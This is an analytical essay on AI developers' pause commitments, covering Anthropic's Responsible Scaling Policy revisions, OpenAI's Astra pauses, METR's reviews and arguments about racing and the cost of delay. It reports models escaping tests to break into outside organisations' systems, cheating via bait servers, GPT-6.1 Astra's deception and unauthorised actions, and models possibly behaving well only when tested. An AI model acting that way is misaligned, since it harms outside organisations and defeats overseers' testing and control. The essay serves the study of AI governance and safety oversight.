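The commitment "We will pause if the risks become unacceptable" leaves the important details open, even though it sounds firm. The following table gives a hypothetical commitment about a danger that became real in July 2026, when models broke into other organisations' computers during tests.

| Part | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Danger | An agent leaves its test environment and breaks into an outside organisation's computers. |
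| Test | Before staff may use a new model, the safety team gives it 3,000 very hard or impossible tasks. Each includes bait, a poorly protected server that would let the model cheat. The safeguards that customers get are switched off. |
| Result that triggers action | The model tries to enter the bait server even once, or the team can't finish the test. |
| Action | Within an hour, staff stop training the model and stop every run in which it can use tools. |
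| Who decides | The head of safety orders the stop. Only the board can lift it, and it must publish its reasons. |
| Who checks | An outside evaluator chooses a third of the tasks, sees all the records, and publishes its findings without needing the company's permission. |
| What lets work resume | The team finds the cause and fixes it, and the new version passes 3,000 fresh tasks. |

An unfinished test counts as a failure because a company in a hurry could otherwise gain by not testing. The number of tasks matters too. If a model goes for the bait with probability $p$ on each task, its chance of passing $n$ tasks is

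$$(1-p)^n$$

A model that misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks has a probability of $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%, of completing 3,000 tasks without misbehaving. In general, $n$ clean results make any rate of misbehaviour above about $3/n$ unlikely. A hundred clean results would therefore not rule out a model that misbehaves 3% of the time.

The head of safety can stop the work without anyone else's approval because a mistaken stop wastes only some time and money. Lifting a stop by mistake could do far more harm, so lifting one is harder. The last row of the table is easy to forget, but without it nobody knows how long a pause will last, and a company that fears an endless pause has a reason never to start one.

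### Anthropic's pledge and its exceptions

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund of GovAI, an organisation that studies how to govern AI, describe it in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as the first framework of its kind from an AI company. They count 11 companies that have since adopted similar ones.

The policy set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer needs stronger safeguards. It paired these thresholds with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it didn't yet know what models several generations away would need. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

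This pledge had an exception from the start. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to prevent it. A footnote in version 2.0, from October 2024, went much further by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to make a serious effort to persuade the American government to regulate.

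Anthropic also found it difficult to keep to the policy's details. In its own review of the policy's first year, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and could not confidently predict whether its tests left the promised safety margin, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. The three-day delay made little difference to safety. Anthropic also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed and less thorough testing.

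A change Anthropic made in May 2025 is harder to excuse. Until then, the only insiders the ASL-3 security standard didn't require protection against were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor, and perhaps it was. But the company activated ASL-3 for the first time that same month, so the standard became easier to meet just as it began to apply.

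By early 2026, Anthropic was also close to a threshold for automated research, which a model would cross if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely. On 10 February it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on judgements more subjective than it would like. It removed the threshold two weeks later.

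### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped the pledge to pause. It gave three reasons:

- The thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, and by the time such studies finish, stronger models are available.
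- Governments had done less than it hoped. Anthropic had expected that a model crossing a threshold would help persuade them and other companies to act. "We may have crossed it" turned out to be a weak argument.
- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the highest levels. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, describes a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and considers it "currently not possible".

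According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead and the company would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could be very expensive.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do in any case from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons. Two other measures are now only recommendations for the industry: security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights and, at certain thresholds, a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely.

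Two new kinds of document partly make up for the lost pledge. In *Risk Reports*, every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its public models and its more dangerous internal ones, and explains why it is continuing. In a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it sets public goals that it calls ambitious but not "hard commitments". It also commits to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if there is strong evidence that they work better and the cost is comparable.

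The new threshold for automated research is the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic previously used this definition for the higher of its two research thresholds. At the lower one, it would have had to explain how it had reduced the risk of misaligned models to an acceptable level.

Several revisions followed. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but did not commit it to doing so. Under version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in choosing Anthropic's directors, can now ask for an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was the version in force in early December 2026.

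### The charge of broken trust

Some critics say that Anthropic made its pledge look more binding than it was. The company can point to the exception in the footnote and argue that the pledge was always conditional, so dropping it changed less than people feared. This defence is awkward because it implies that Anthropic let many readers believe something false for more than two years. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledges that its biggest change is the move away from the implied promise to pause.

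Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favorably. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and pause, and so fall behind. It could keep the pledge and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that each new model added little danger. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why. They prefer the last option, partly because they never thought a pause was likely. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections.

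They still have several objections. Dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because the release would cause less scandal. A pause would also have shown the world how seriously the company took the danger, which no report will do. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken them without adding Risk Reports of their own. The final objection is that Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if the real problem is that no company can realistically stop alone.

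The critics seem to have a stronger case about trust than about immediate danger. Nobody has shown that the old policy would have stopped any model released in 2026. However, a promise is useful only if people expect the company to keep it when doing so becomes difficult, and Anthropic gave this one up before it had ever required a pause. Readers therefore have good reason to check its next commitment for exceptions.

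### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI paused in 2026, and its case shows what a developer gives up by pausing. Its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and has two main thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI has released models rated High after adding safeguards. A model rated Critical needs stronger safeguards even during development.

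OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines Critical for cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target.

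The first stop, which was unrelated to these thresholds, came right after the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then examined the remaining work case by case and let each project resume once it was safe.

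On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model that had played no part in the July attack. It stopped all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and informed the White House. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading laboratory had slowed one of its own models because of its hacking ability.

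On 18 August 2026, OpenAI gave more details in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and test the safeguards. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A few days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that it didn't need to slow down because its own safeguards were good enough.

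OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after the new safety and security requirements were in place. By 1 September it had decided that Astra really was Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took over the computer when someone opened a file. It had also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

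OpenAI still judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help in one test, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the models were given very hard tasks and bait that would let them cheat, much like the invented commitment above. Sol took the bait in 56% of trials and Astra in none.

The result on bait is encouraging, although it came from a test that OpenAI designed after the attack it was meant to prevent. The refusal rate is less reassuring than it looks. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would succeed at least once with a probability of

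$$1 - 0.915^{20} \approx 0.83$$

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also relies on classifiers and watches for suspicious accounts. Still, the company had to decide for itself how much protection was enough.

GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, first for a limited set of organisations and then for paying customers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Fortune (2026) put the delay at a few weeks. Only a small group, including the American government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, got Astra's full hacking abilities at first. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate work by people trying to repair their own systems, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

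The next decision, which OpenAI confirmed on 28 September, was not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour. The release had been planned for October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company found high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. By shelving it, OpenAI gave up a model that was supposed to be much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Deception is also hardest to notice in that kind of work.

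Customers got the next Astra, GPT-6.2, on 17 November, about two to seven weeks later than they would have got a new model under the October plan. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity and High in both other areas. Because OpenAI tests alignment before internal use, 6.2 presumably met a standard that 6.1 had missed, but outsiders can't tell from "didn't quite meet the bar" where the bar was or how far apart the two models were.

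A day after the release, OpenAI described its current safeguards. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that training now takes place without an internet connection, and that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A person or an automated system still has to notice the problem before anyone can give that order. In August, OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of a warning sign. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false, or they had to pause the work.

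### METR's review and Anthropic's November threshold

Anthropic made no comparable stop in August. In its Risk Report that month, it argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR checked this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training.

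This agreement is worrying because limited capability is the one protection that AI companies are working to remove. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

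The review was fairly light and relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting the criticism appear. But a company with a veto might be less tolerant of a review that concluded it should stop.

METR's review of the section on automated research followed on 5 November. METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, and wrote that the Risk Report had understated how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Five days later, in documents for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic had written a day earlier that its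 newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model, while the later one is "based on what we expect from future models" and on the company's overall rate of progress.

Reaching the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause. Williams and Freund describe version 3.0 as requiring the company to pursue the relevant goals on its Roadmap. Under the old policy, even the lower research threshold would have required it to show that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

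On the other hand, Anthropic declared the threshold crossed before it was certain, which is what a cautious company should do. This fits its argument that people are more willing to admit they have crossed a line if the consequences are bearable. But this is only one case, and a company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose such things.

### Why conditions fail

The threshold for accelerated progress shows how hard it is to write a clear condition. Readers of version 3.0 couldn't tell whether it meant that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. Suppose half of all progress comes from researchers' ideas and half from added computing power. Doubling the researchers' output would then make progress only 1.5 times as fast, so a company could have met the threshold under one reading but not the other. Version 3.1 defines the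 threshold by the pace of capabilities, but that is also hard to measure, as METR's wide range of estimates for Anthropic shows.

OpenAI's definition of Critical has similar gaps. It requires attacks on "many" well-protected systems, and honest experts could disagree about whether five is many. A condition can also leave out the danger that arises first. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy no longer mentioned cyber operations, which the company had kept under active assessment. Less than six months later, hacking became the first area in which OpenAI could not rule out a Critical model.

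Even a clear condition can fail if the test behind it misses the behaviour. The 3,000 tasks in the invented commitment would catch most models that take the bait once in 1,000 tasks. But Anthropic's models entered real organisations' systems in about 1 in 23,500 test runs. A model that misbehaved that rarely would pass all 3,000 tasks about 88% of the time. Catching it reliably would take about 70,000 tasks. More tasks wouldn't help if the model recognised the test and behaved well only for that reason. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this possibility among the limitations of its argument, along with the possibility that abilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

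One remedy is to require developers to stop unless tests show that the model is safe enough, rather than only when tests show that it is dangerous. Developers would then wait when the results are uncertain instead of continuing. OpenAI followed something like this rule in August, when it acted once it could no longer rule out Critical ability, more than three weeks before it was sure. Such a rule will sometimes delay a harmless model, and if tests can never rule out the danger, the pause could last indefinitely.

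Another weak point is the *marginal-risk clause*, which lets a developer relax its safeguards if other models already pose the same danger. The reasoning is sound for one company, since criminals can get the same help elsewhere. But suppose five developers offer equally dangerous models, and the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year as long as any of them lacks strong safeguards. Each developer can truthfully say that protecting its own model would change almost nothing, so all five do nothing, even though together they could remove most of the risk.

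The baseline can also creep upwards. If each new model is allowed to be 10% more dangerous than the worst one already available, the danger after ten releases is

$$1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$$

times as great as at the start, and no developer has ever taken more than a small step. Version 3.0 has two protections against this. Risk Reports have to give the overall risk as well as the marginal risk, and if a decision to continue relies partly on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. A company could still publish that the total risk is unacceptable and go ahead. Common rules for all developers, which OpenAI has since proposed, would deal with the problem more directly.

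The people who judge whether a condition has been met usually work for the company that would have to stop. Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. Version 3.0 of its policy requires an outside review only if a report is significantly redacted and also covers a model able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields that matter for international security. Version 3.2 improved on this by allowing the trust to ask for a review earlier.

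The Roadmap shows how self-grading works in practice. One goal was to build a system that finds ways around Anthropic's classifiers at least as well as all participants in its public reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was demanding and specific, which makes the success more believable, but Anthropic designed the comparison used to judge it. Another goal was to "launch" ambitious security projects, which the company could do even if none of them worked.

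Outsiders can't be sure who assesses catastrophic risks at OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports that the Financial Times described the team responsible for this work as disbanded in July. OpenAI says the team remains. A commitment that names the person who can order a stop, and requires the company to announce any change, would make such a dispute less likely.

### The case for flexible rules

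The best argument against responding to these failures with stricter rules that never change is that companies write the rules when they know least. In September 2023, language models were essentially chat programs, and few people could have specified sensible security requirements for thousands of agents that write code and exchange messages. A fixed rule from that time might have stopped harmless work and failed to cover the attack on Hugging Face.

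OpenAI's record gives this argument some support, since people who followed only the written thresholds would have been less careful. Its first stop in July was a response to an accident. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for deception and for exceeding its instructions, neither of which appears in the cyber threshold. OpenAI also wrote in August that it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework.

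Rigid rules can also make companies less honest. If crossing a threshold means an indefinite pause, everyone involved has a reason to find that the model is just below it. A milder consequence, such as a public report and extra monitoring, may produce earlier warnings. A promise that few people believe the company will keep is harmful if governments rely on it and put off making laws.

But in all of OpenAI's examples, flexibility led to *more* caution. People usually worry that a company will use the same freedom to continue. Rules can treat the two cases differently by letting a company tighten a condition at any time, but requiring it to announce a looser one six months ahead, get approval from someone outside the company, and keep the old condition for any model already in training. Under such a rule, Anthropic could still have corrected outdated parts of its policy, but it could not have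 relaxed its ASL-3 security standard in the month the standard first applied, or removed a research threshold two weeks after admitting how hard it had become to show that its model was still below that threshold.

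## Weighing the case for building at all

Promises to slow down take for granted that a company should be building frontier models in the first place. Some of the people who run these companies think AI could kill millions of people, and they build it anyway. Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, set out much of their reasoning in January 2026, and he has added to it in several essays since. The argument has four premises:

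1. Powerful AI will come whether or not any particular company builds it.
2. How dangerous it will be depends on who leads its development.
3. A careful developer has to be at the frontier to influence the others.
4. Its presence there doesn't speed up the race enough to cancel out the gain.

If all four are true, a careful company should build frontier models even though they are dangerous. If one of them is badly wrong, the company needs another justification, such as the benefits of AI itself.

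### Will powerful AI come anyway?

Amodei writes that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't build it, "others will do so nearly as fast". He argues that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he sees no way to persuade them to stop. He therefore calls stopping, or even slowing down substantially, "fundamentally untenable".

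This argument is convincing for a single company. At least four American laboratories compete at or near the frontier, and OpenAI expects that models anyone can download will soon match the hacking abilities of its own models. If Anthropic had closed in January, the other laboratories would probably have hired its staff.

The claim is much weaker when applied to everyone at once. Amodei supports it by arguing that AI is enormously valuable and that nobody could enforce an agreement. In the same essay, he criticises people who think an AI takeover is inevitable for relying on "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives". His prediction about governments is open to the same criticism, since nobody has seriously tried to reach such an agreement and failed.

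Amodei also thinks the democracies could slow their rivals by a few years by refusing to sell them chips and chipmaking machines. But if control over chips can slow a country that wants to race, it could also help enforce an agreement with a country that is willing to stop. He traces the inevitability of AI back to the invention of the transistor, or even to fire. That may be true, but people are arguing about whether AI has to arrive in 2028 or could arrive in 2038, and his argument doesn't settle that.

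### Does it matter who leads?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how developers train their models, what safeguards they add, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the view, held by some, that this risk is fixed like the odds of a dice roll, and thinks the right choices can make it very small.

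He is right that these choices make a difference. Astra refused far more requests for forbidden hacking help than GPT-5.6 Sol had, although both came from the same company. It is less clear that the leading companies differ as much as the argument requires. Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations' systems, and METR thought the risk from them was low mainly because their abilities were limited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models, but complains that Amodei merely asserts that the same kind of competence will be enough later.

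Some dangers would remain even if the leader made no technical mistakes. *Against racing to AGI* lists five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- Misaligned AI takes over.
- The people who control an obedient AI use it to dominate everyone else.
- A country starts a war to keep its rival from getting powerful AI first.
- Many smaller disruptions add up to a collapse.
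- People gradually hand over so much to AI systems that they can no longer take it back.

Better alignment would solve only the first of these problems directly. A government that fears losing the race has the same reason to start a war whether the leading American company is careful or careless.

### Influence at the frontier, and its price

Anthropic calls its strategy a "race to the top". When people accept a job there because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but points out that candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. The 11 companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic did are firmer evidence of its influence, although they may also copy its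 decision to drop the promise to pause.

None of this requires Anthropic to be in the lead. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is behind. METR also has a good deal of influence, though it doesn't build frontier models.

A better reason for being at the frontier is that safety researchers need strong models to study. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares studying the models of 2023 to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. However, this is a reason to give safety researchers access to strong models, which they can have without training the models themselves. Anthropic now gives outside evaluators much the same access as its employees have.

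Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Competitors copy Anthropic's safety practices, but they also try to match its models. Nobody has measured either effect, so the best available test is rough. If McAleese is right that a year of alignment research removes about one percentage point of risk, and Anthropic's existence has brought superintelligence forward by three months, its influence on competitors' safety practices has to lower the risk by more than a quarter of a point to make up for it.

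An influential company could achieve that. But the more successful it becomes, the more it speeds up the race, because the leader sets the pace and a follower adds little speed. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is now winning. So the four premises make a reasonable case for a careful company to keep up with the others, but a considerably weaker one for overtaking them.

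### The race between countries

Some people who accept all this criticism still think the United States has to build powerful AI before China does. *Against racing to AGI* represents their view with a table of payoffs. In each cell, the first number is country A's payoff and the second is country B's. The numbers only show how each country ranks the outcomes.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
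| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory, A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if neither raced.

The paper then argues that a race would make catastrophes more likely, and lowers the payoff when both countries race from 2 to 1. Neither country has a reason to leave the race, because it would get 0 if the other kept racing. To change this, the value of racing *alone* has to fall as well. If it fell from 4 to 2, each country would prefer to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same. The two governments would then mainly need a way to check on each other.

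There are good reasons to think that winning a race to very powerful AI is worth less than people assume. *Against racing to AGI* argues that the first country to have it may need a long lead to dominate all the others, which is the usual fear. On an imaginary scale of AI capability, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. The winner would also still face most of the five dangers, and a race could unsettle nuclear deterrence. For example, if AI made it possible to find an enemy's submarines, both sides would have to worry about a surprise attack.

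Racing leaves safety researchers less time with the models at each level of capability, although people who favour it often say that it helps safety, because researchers learn more from stronger models and can use them as assistants. Racing also makes much of the researchers' work less useful. Carlsmith distinguishes the level of capability that a developer can handle safely from the level it has reached. Safety tests can show that a developer is about to pass the safe level, but this only helps if somebody can then stop, and a company or country that is racing can't. Laws and treaties also take time to negotiate, however good the models become.

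The paper says racing might be justified if the other side were certain to race. It calls this implausible, and adds that each side's behaviour affects the other's. This is probably right, but it is a judgement about the Chinese government rather than about AI.

### The cost of a year's delay

Even without a race, a delay would have a downside, because AI could do a great deal of good. Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

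A simple rule weighs the two sides. Waiting is worthwhile if

$$\Delta p \times L > C$$

Here $\Delta p$ is how much the delay lowers the probability of a catastrophe, $L$ is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and $C$ is the harm done by the delay. Suppose that waiting a year lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With about 8 billion people alive, that saves 8 million lives on average. About 60 million people die each year, so the delay loses as many lives as it saves if AI would have prevented 8 million of those deaths, or about 13%. If AI would have prevented fewer, it is better to wait.

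The same calculation shows how much safer a year's delay has to make the world for other estimates of the benefit.

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Deaths caused by a year's delay | Fall in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 8 million | 0.1 points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.4 points |
| 100% | 60 million | 0.75 points |

If McAleese is right to guess that each year of work lowers the risk by one percentage point, waiting is the better choice even if AI would prevent every death. But if a year's work lowers the risk by only a twentieth of a point, waiting is better only if AI would prevent fewer than about 7% of deaths. Waiting could also leave the risk unchanged or raise it, for example if the researchers waste the extra time or a less careful developer takes the lead.

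Counting lives gives a child's death the same weight as a 90-year-old's. Suppose that the average person would lose 40 years of life to extinction, while someone whose death was prevented would gain 10. Reducing extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points would then save 320 million years of life, and AI would have to prevent about 53% of deaths, not 13%, for the delay to break even.

There are also reasons to doubt that a year's delay would set cures back a full year. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and that AI's discoveries would jam that process without reforms. If trials are the bottleneck, stronger models will help patients less than one might expect. Doctors and scientists could also keep using existing models during a slowdown, so patients would lose only what better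 models would have added.

However, the case for building is strengthened by the fact that a delay also postpones every later advance. If AI prevents few deaths at first but half of all deaths twenty years later, the number of lives lost to a year's delay is closer to 30 million than to the small number AI would save in its first year.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

So far, we have counted only people alive now among those lost to extinction. If another 100 billion people would otherwise live in the future, an invented but modest number, lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves 100 million of them on average. That is more than the number of people who die in a year, so waiting would be better even if AI could abolish death.

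With so many lives at stake, the medical benefits hardly matter, and the best choice is the one that minimizes the total risk of existential catastrophe. Delaying AI isn't always that choice, because AI could protect humanity from other dangers. McAleese distinguishes *step risks*, which come from a single transition such as the creation of superintelligent AI, from *state risks*, which build up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable. Waiting reduces the step risk but lets state risks accumulate.

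Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add very little to the risk of waiting. Their total risk is about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 percentage points a year, while McAleese hopes that a year of alignment research would reduce the risk from AI by one percentage point. Engineered pandemics and other new technologies are a more serious reason to hurry. On this view, people should delay superintelligence for as long as another year of research would reduce the risk from AI by more than a year of waiting adds to other risks.

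### Growth against extinction

An economist might object that AI could also make people much richer. In *The AI Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2024) examines when a society should continue with AI that brings both rapid growth and a risk of extinction. In his main example, AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance of ending the world each year.

People in the model have *log utility*, which means that each doubling of income adds the same amount to their wellbeing. A year of 10% growth then always adds 0.10 units. At the start, being alive for a year is worth about 6 units, and this rises as people get richer. A 1% chance of extinction costs them 1% of that value. They should stop using AI when the yearly gain no longer exceeds the yearly loss, which happens after $T$ years:

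$$0.10 = 0.01 \times (6 + 0.10\,T)$$

The solution is $T = 40$. By then, incomes are about 55 times as high, but there is about a 33% chance that everyone has died. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, Jones himself found the result surprising.

The result is also very sensitive to the assumptions. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the loss at the start is 0.12, more than the gain of 0.10, and people should never begin. If extra income loses its value faster, with a risk aversion of 2 instead of the 1 in log utility, people would stop after about four and a half years, having accepted a total risk of about 4%. This seems closer to how most people would choose, since someone with a comfortable income would have to value extra money very highly to accept a one in three chance of death in exchange for 55 times as much.

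The basic model also assumes that the risk is the same every year, so in the model there is no benefit to waiting for safer AI. A later forum post, also called *The AI dilemma*, summarises the paper for non-economists and adds the option of a pause to the model. In August 2025, its author reported that correcting an error in the code for calculating the best pause made pausing the better choice in some cases where it had not been before. Jones's model is useful for finding out which assumptions matter, but it is not a sound basis for choosing a level of risk.

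### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would be best for people who already exist. He thinks developing superintelligence is more like a risky operation on a patient who would otherwise die than like Russian roulette. Everyone alive today will die of something, and superintelligence might be able to prevent that.

In his simplest model, people have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it succeeded in keeping them as healthy as young adults, they would live for about 1,400. If $p$ is the probability that it kills everyone instead, launching it increases life expectancy when

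$$(1-p) \times 1400 > 40$$

This is true as long as $p$ is below about 97%. Bostrom does not mean that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model leaves out a lot, such as the possibility that the thousandth year of a life is worth less than the fiftieth, and he goes on to consider more complicated models.

The 97% is also easy to misread as a reason to hurry. It comes from a comparison between launching now and *never* launching, but the realistic alternative is to launch a little later. Waiting a year means that about 0.75% of people die before they can benefit. On the same assumptions, waiting is better if it lowers the risk by more than

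$$(1-p) \times 0.75\%$$

If the risk is 20%, even someone who believes in 1,400-year lives and doesn't care about future generations should wait for as long as each year of safety research lowers it by at least 0.6 percentage points.

Bostrom's more complicated models include progress in safety, and under many settings the best policy is to move quickly to very capable AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes his phrase for this, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause gives researchers extra time when they have the most relevant AI systems to study. But a pause just before full deployment comes too late if a model is dangerous during testing, and the attack on Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

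The mathematician Olle Haggstrom read Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom said in the forum version that he had left out the view that counts future people. In a discussion of the paper, he added that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, but that it could be one part of a more plausible view. This is a fair defence, but it also means that nobody can cite the paper as a recommendation to go ahead.

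### What a pause could mean

If waiting is sometimes worthwhile, someone has to decide what should wait. In his essay on Windows on Theory, Barak lists six activities that a "pause" could cover. The table's second column, which does not come from Barak, gives one difficulty with pausing each activity.

| Activity to pause | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Training new, bigger and better models | Developers could still improve existing models considerably |
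| Improving current models after pretraining | Much of this work makes them safer |
| All AI research | Safety research stops as well |
| Only research that makes models more capable | Somebody has to decide which projects count |
| Expanding the use of AI | Stronger models could build up inside the laboratories |
| Running existing models | Nearly a billion people would lose ChatGPT |

Two people who support "a pause" may want very different things. Barak finds a pause most convincing as a way to let safety research catch up. He is less sure that governments would use the time well. They reacted quickly to COVID-19 but very slowly to climate change, and the danger from AI may look more like climate change to them.

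Verification is the hardest practical problem. Inspectors would have to tell safety research from capability research, which even the researchers can find difficult. A developer might also disguise training as the ordinary running of a finished model. Very intrusive inspections could catch this, but they would give the inspectors a lot of power. One proposal, *AI breakout time*, is modelled on the old nuclear agreement with Iran, which was supposed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb so that other countries would have time to react if it cheated. An AI agreement could keep developers at a similar distance from a forbidden level of capability. This is more realistic than trying to detect every violation immediately, but nobody yet knows how to measure the distance for AI.

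Another worry is a rush before or after the pause. If companies can't train new models but can still sell the old ones, Barak expects them to fight even harder for customers before training resumes. Countries might do as much research as they can just below the limit. Developers could also stockpile hardware. If they doubled their computing power every year during a two-year pause, their first training run afterwards could be four times as large as the last one before it. A limit on chips would prevent this buildup, which a limit on training alone would allow.

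A pause could also entrench the current leaders, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the countries that had already tested a bomb. An agreement could instead let the others catch up to the leader and go no further, but then more companies would have the most dangerous models. Barak thinks a verified pause should be among the options, and adds that it needn't concentrate power if it comes with openness about research and wide access to existing AI.

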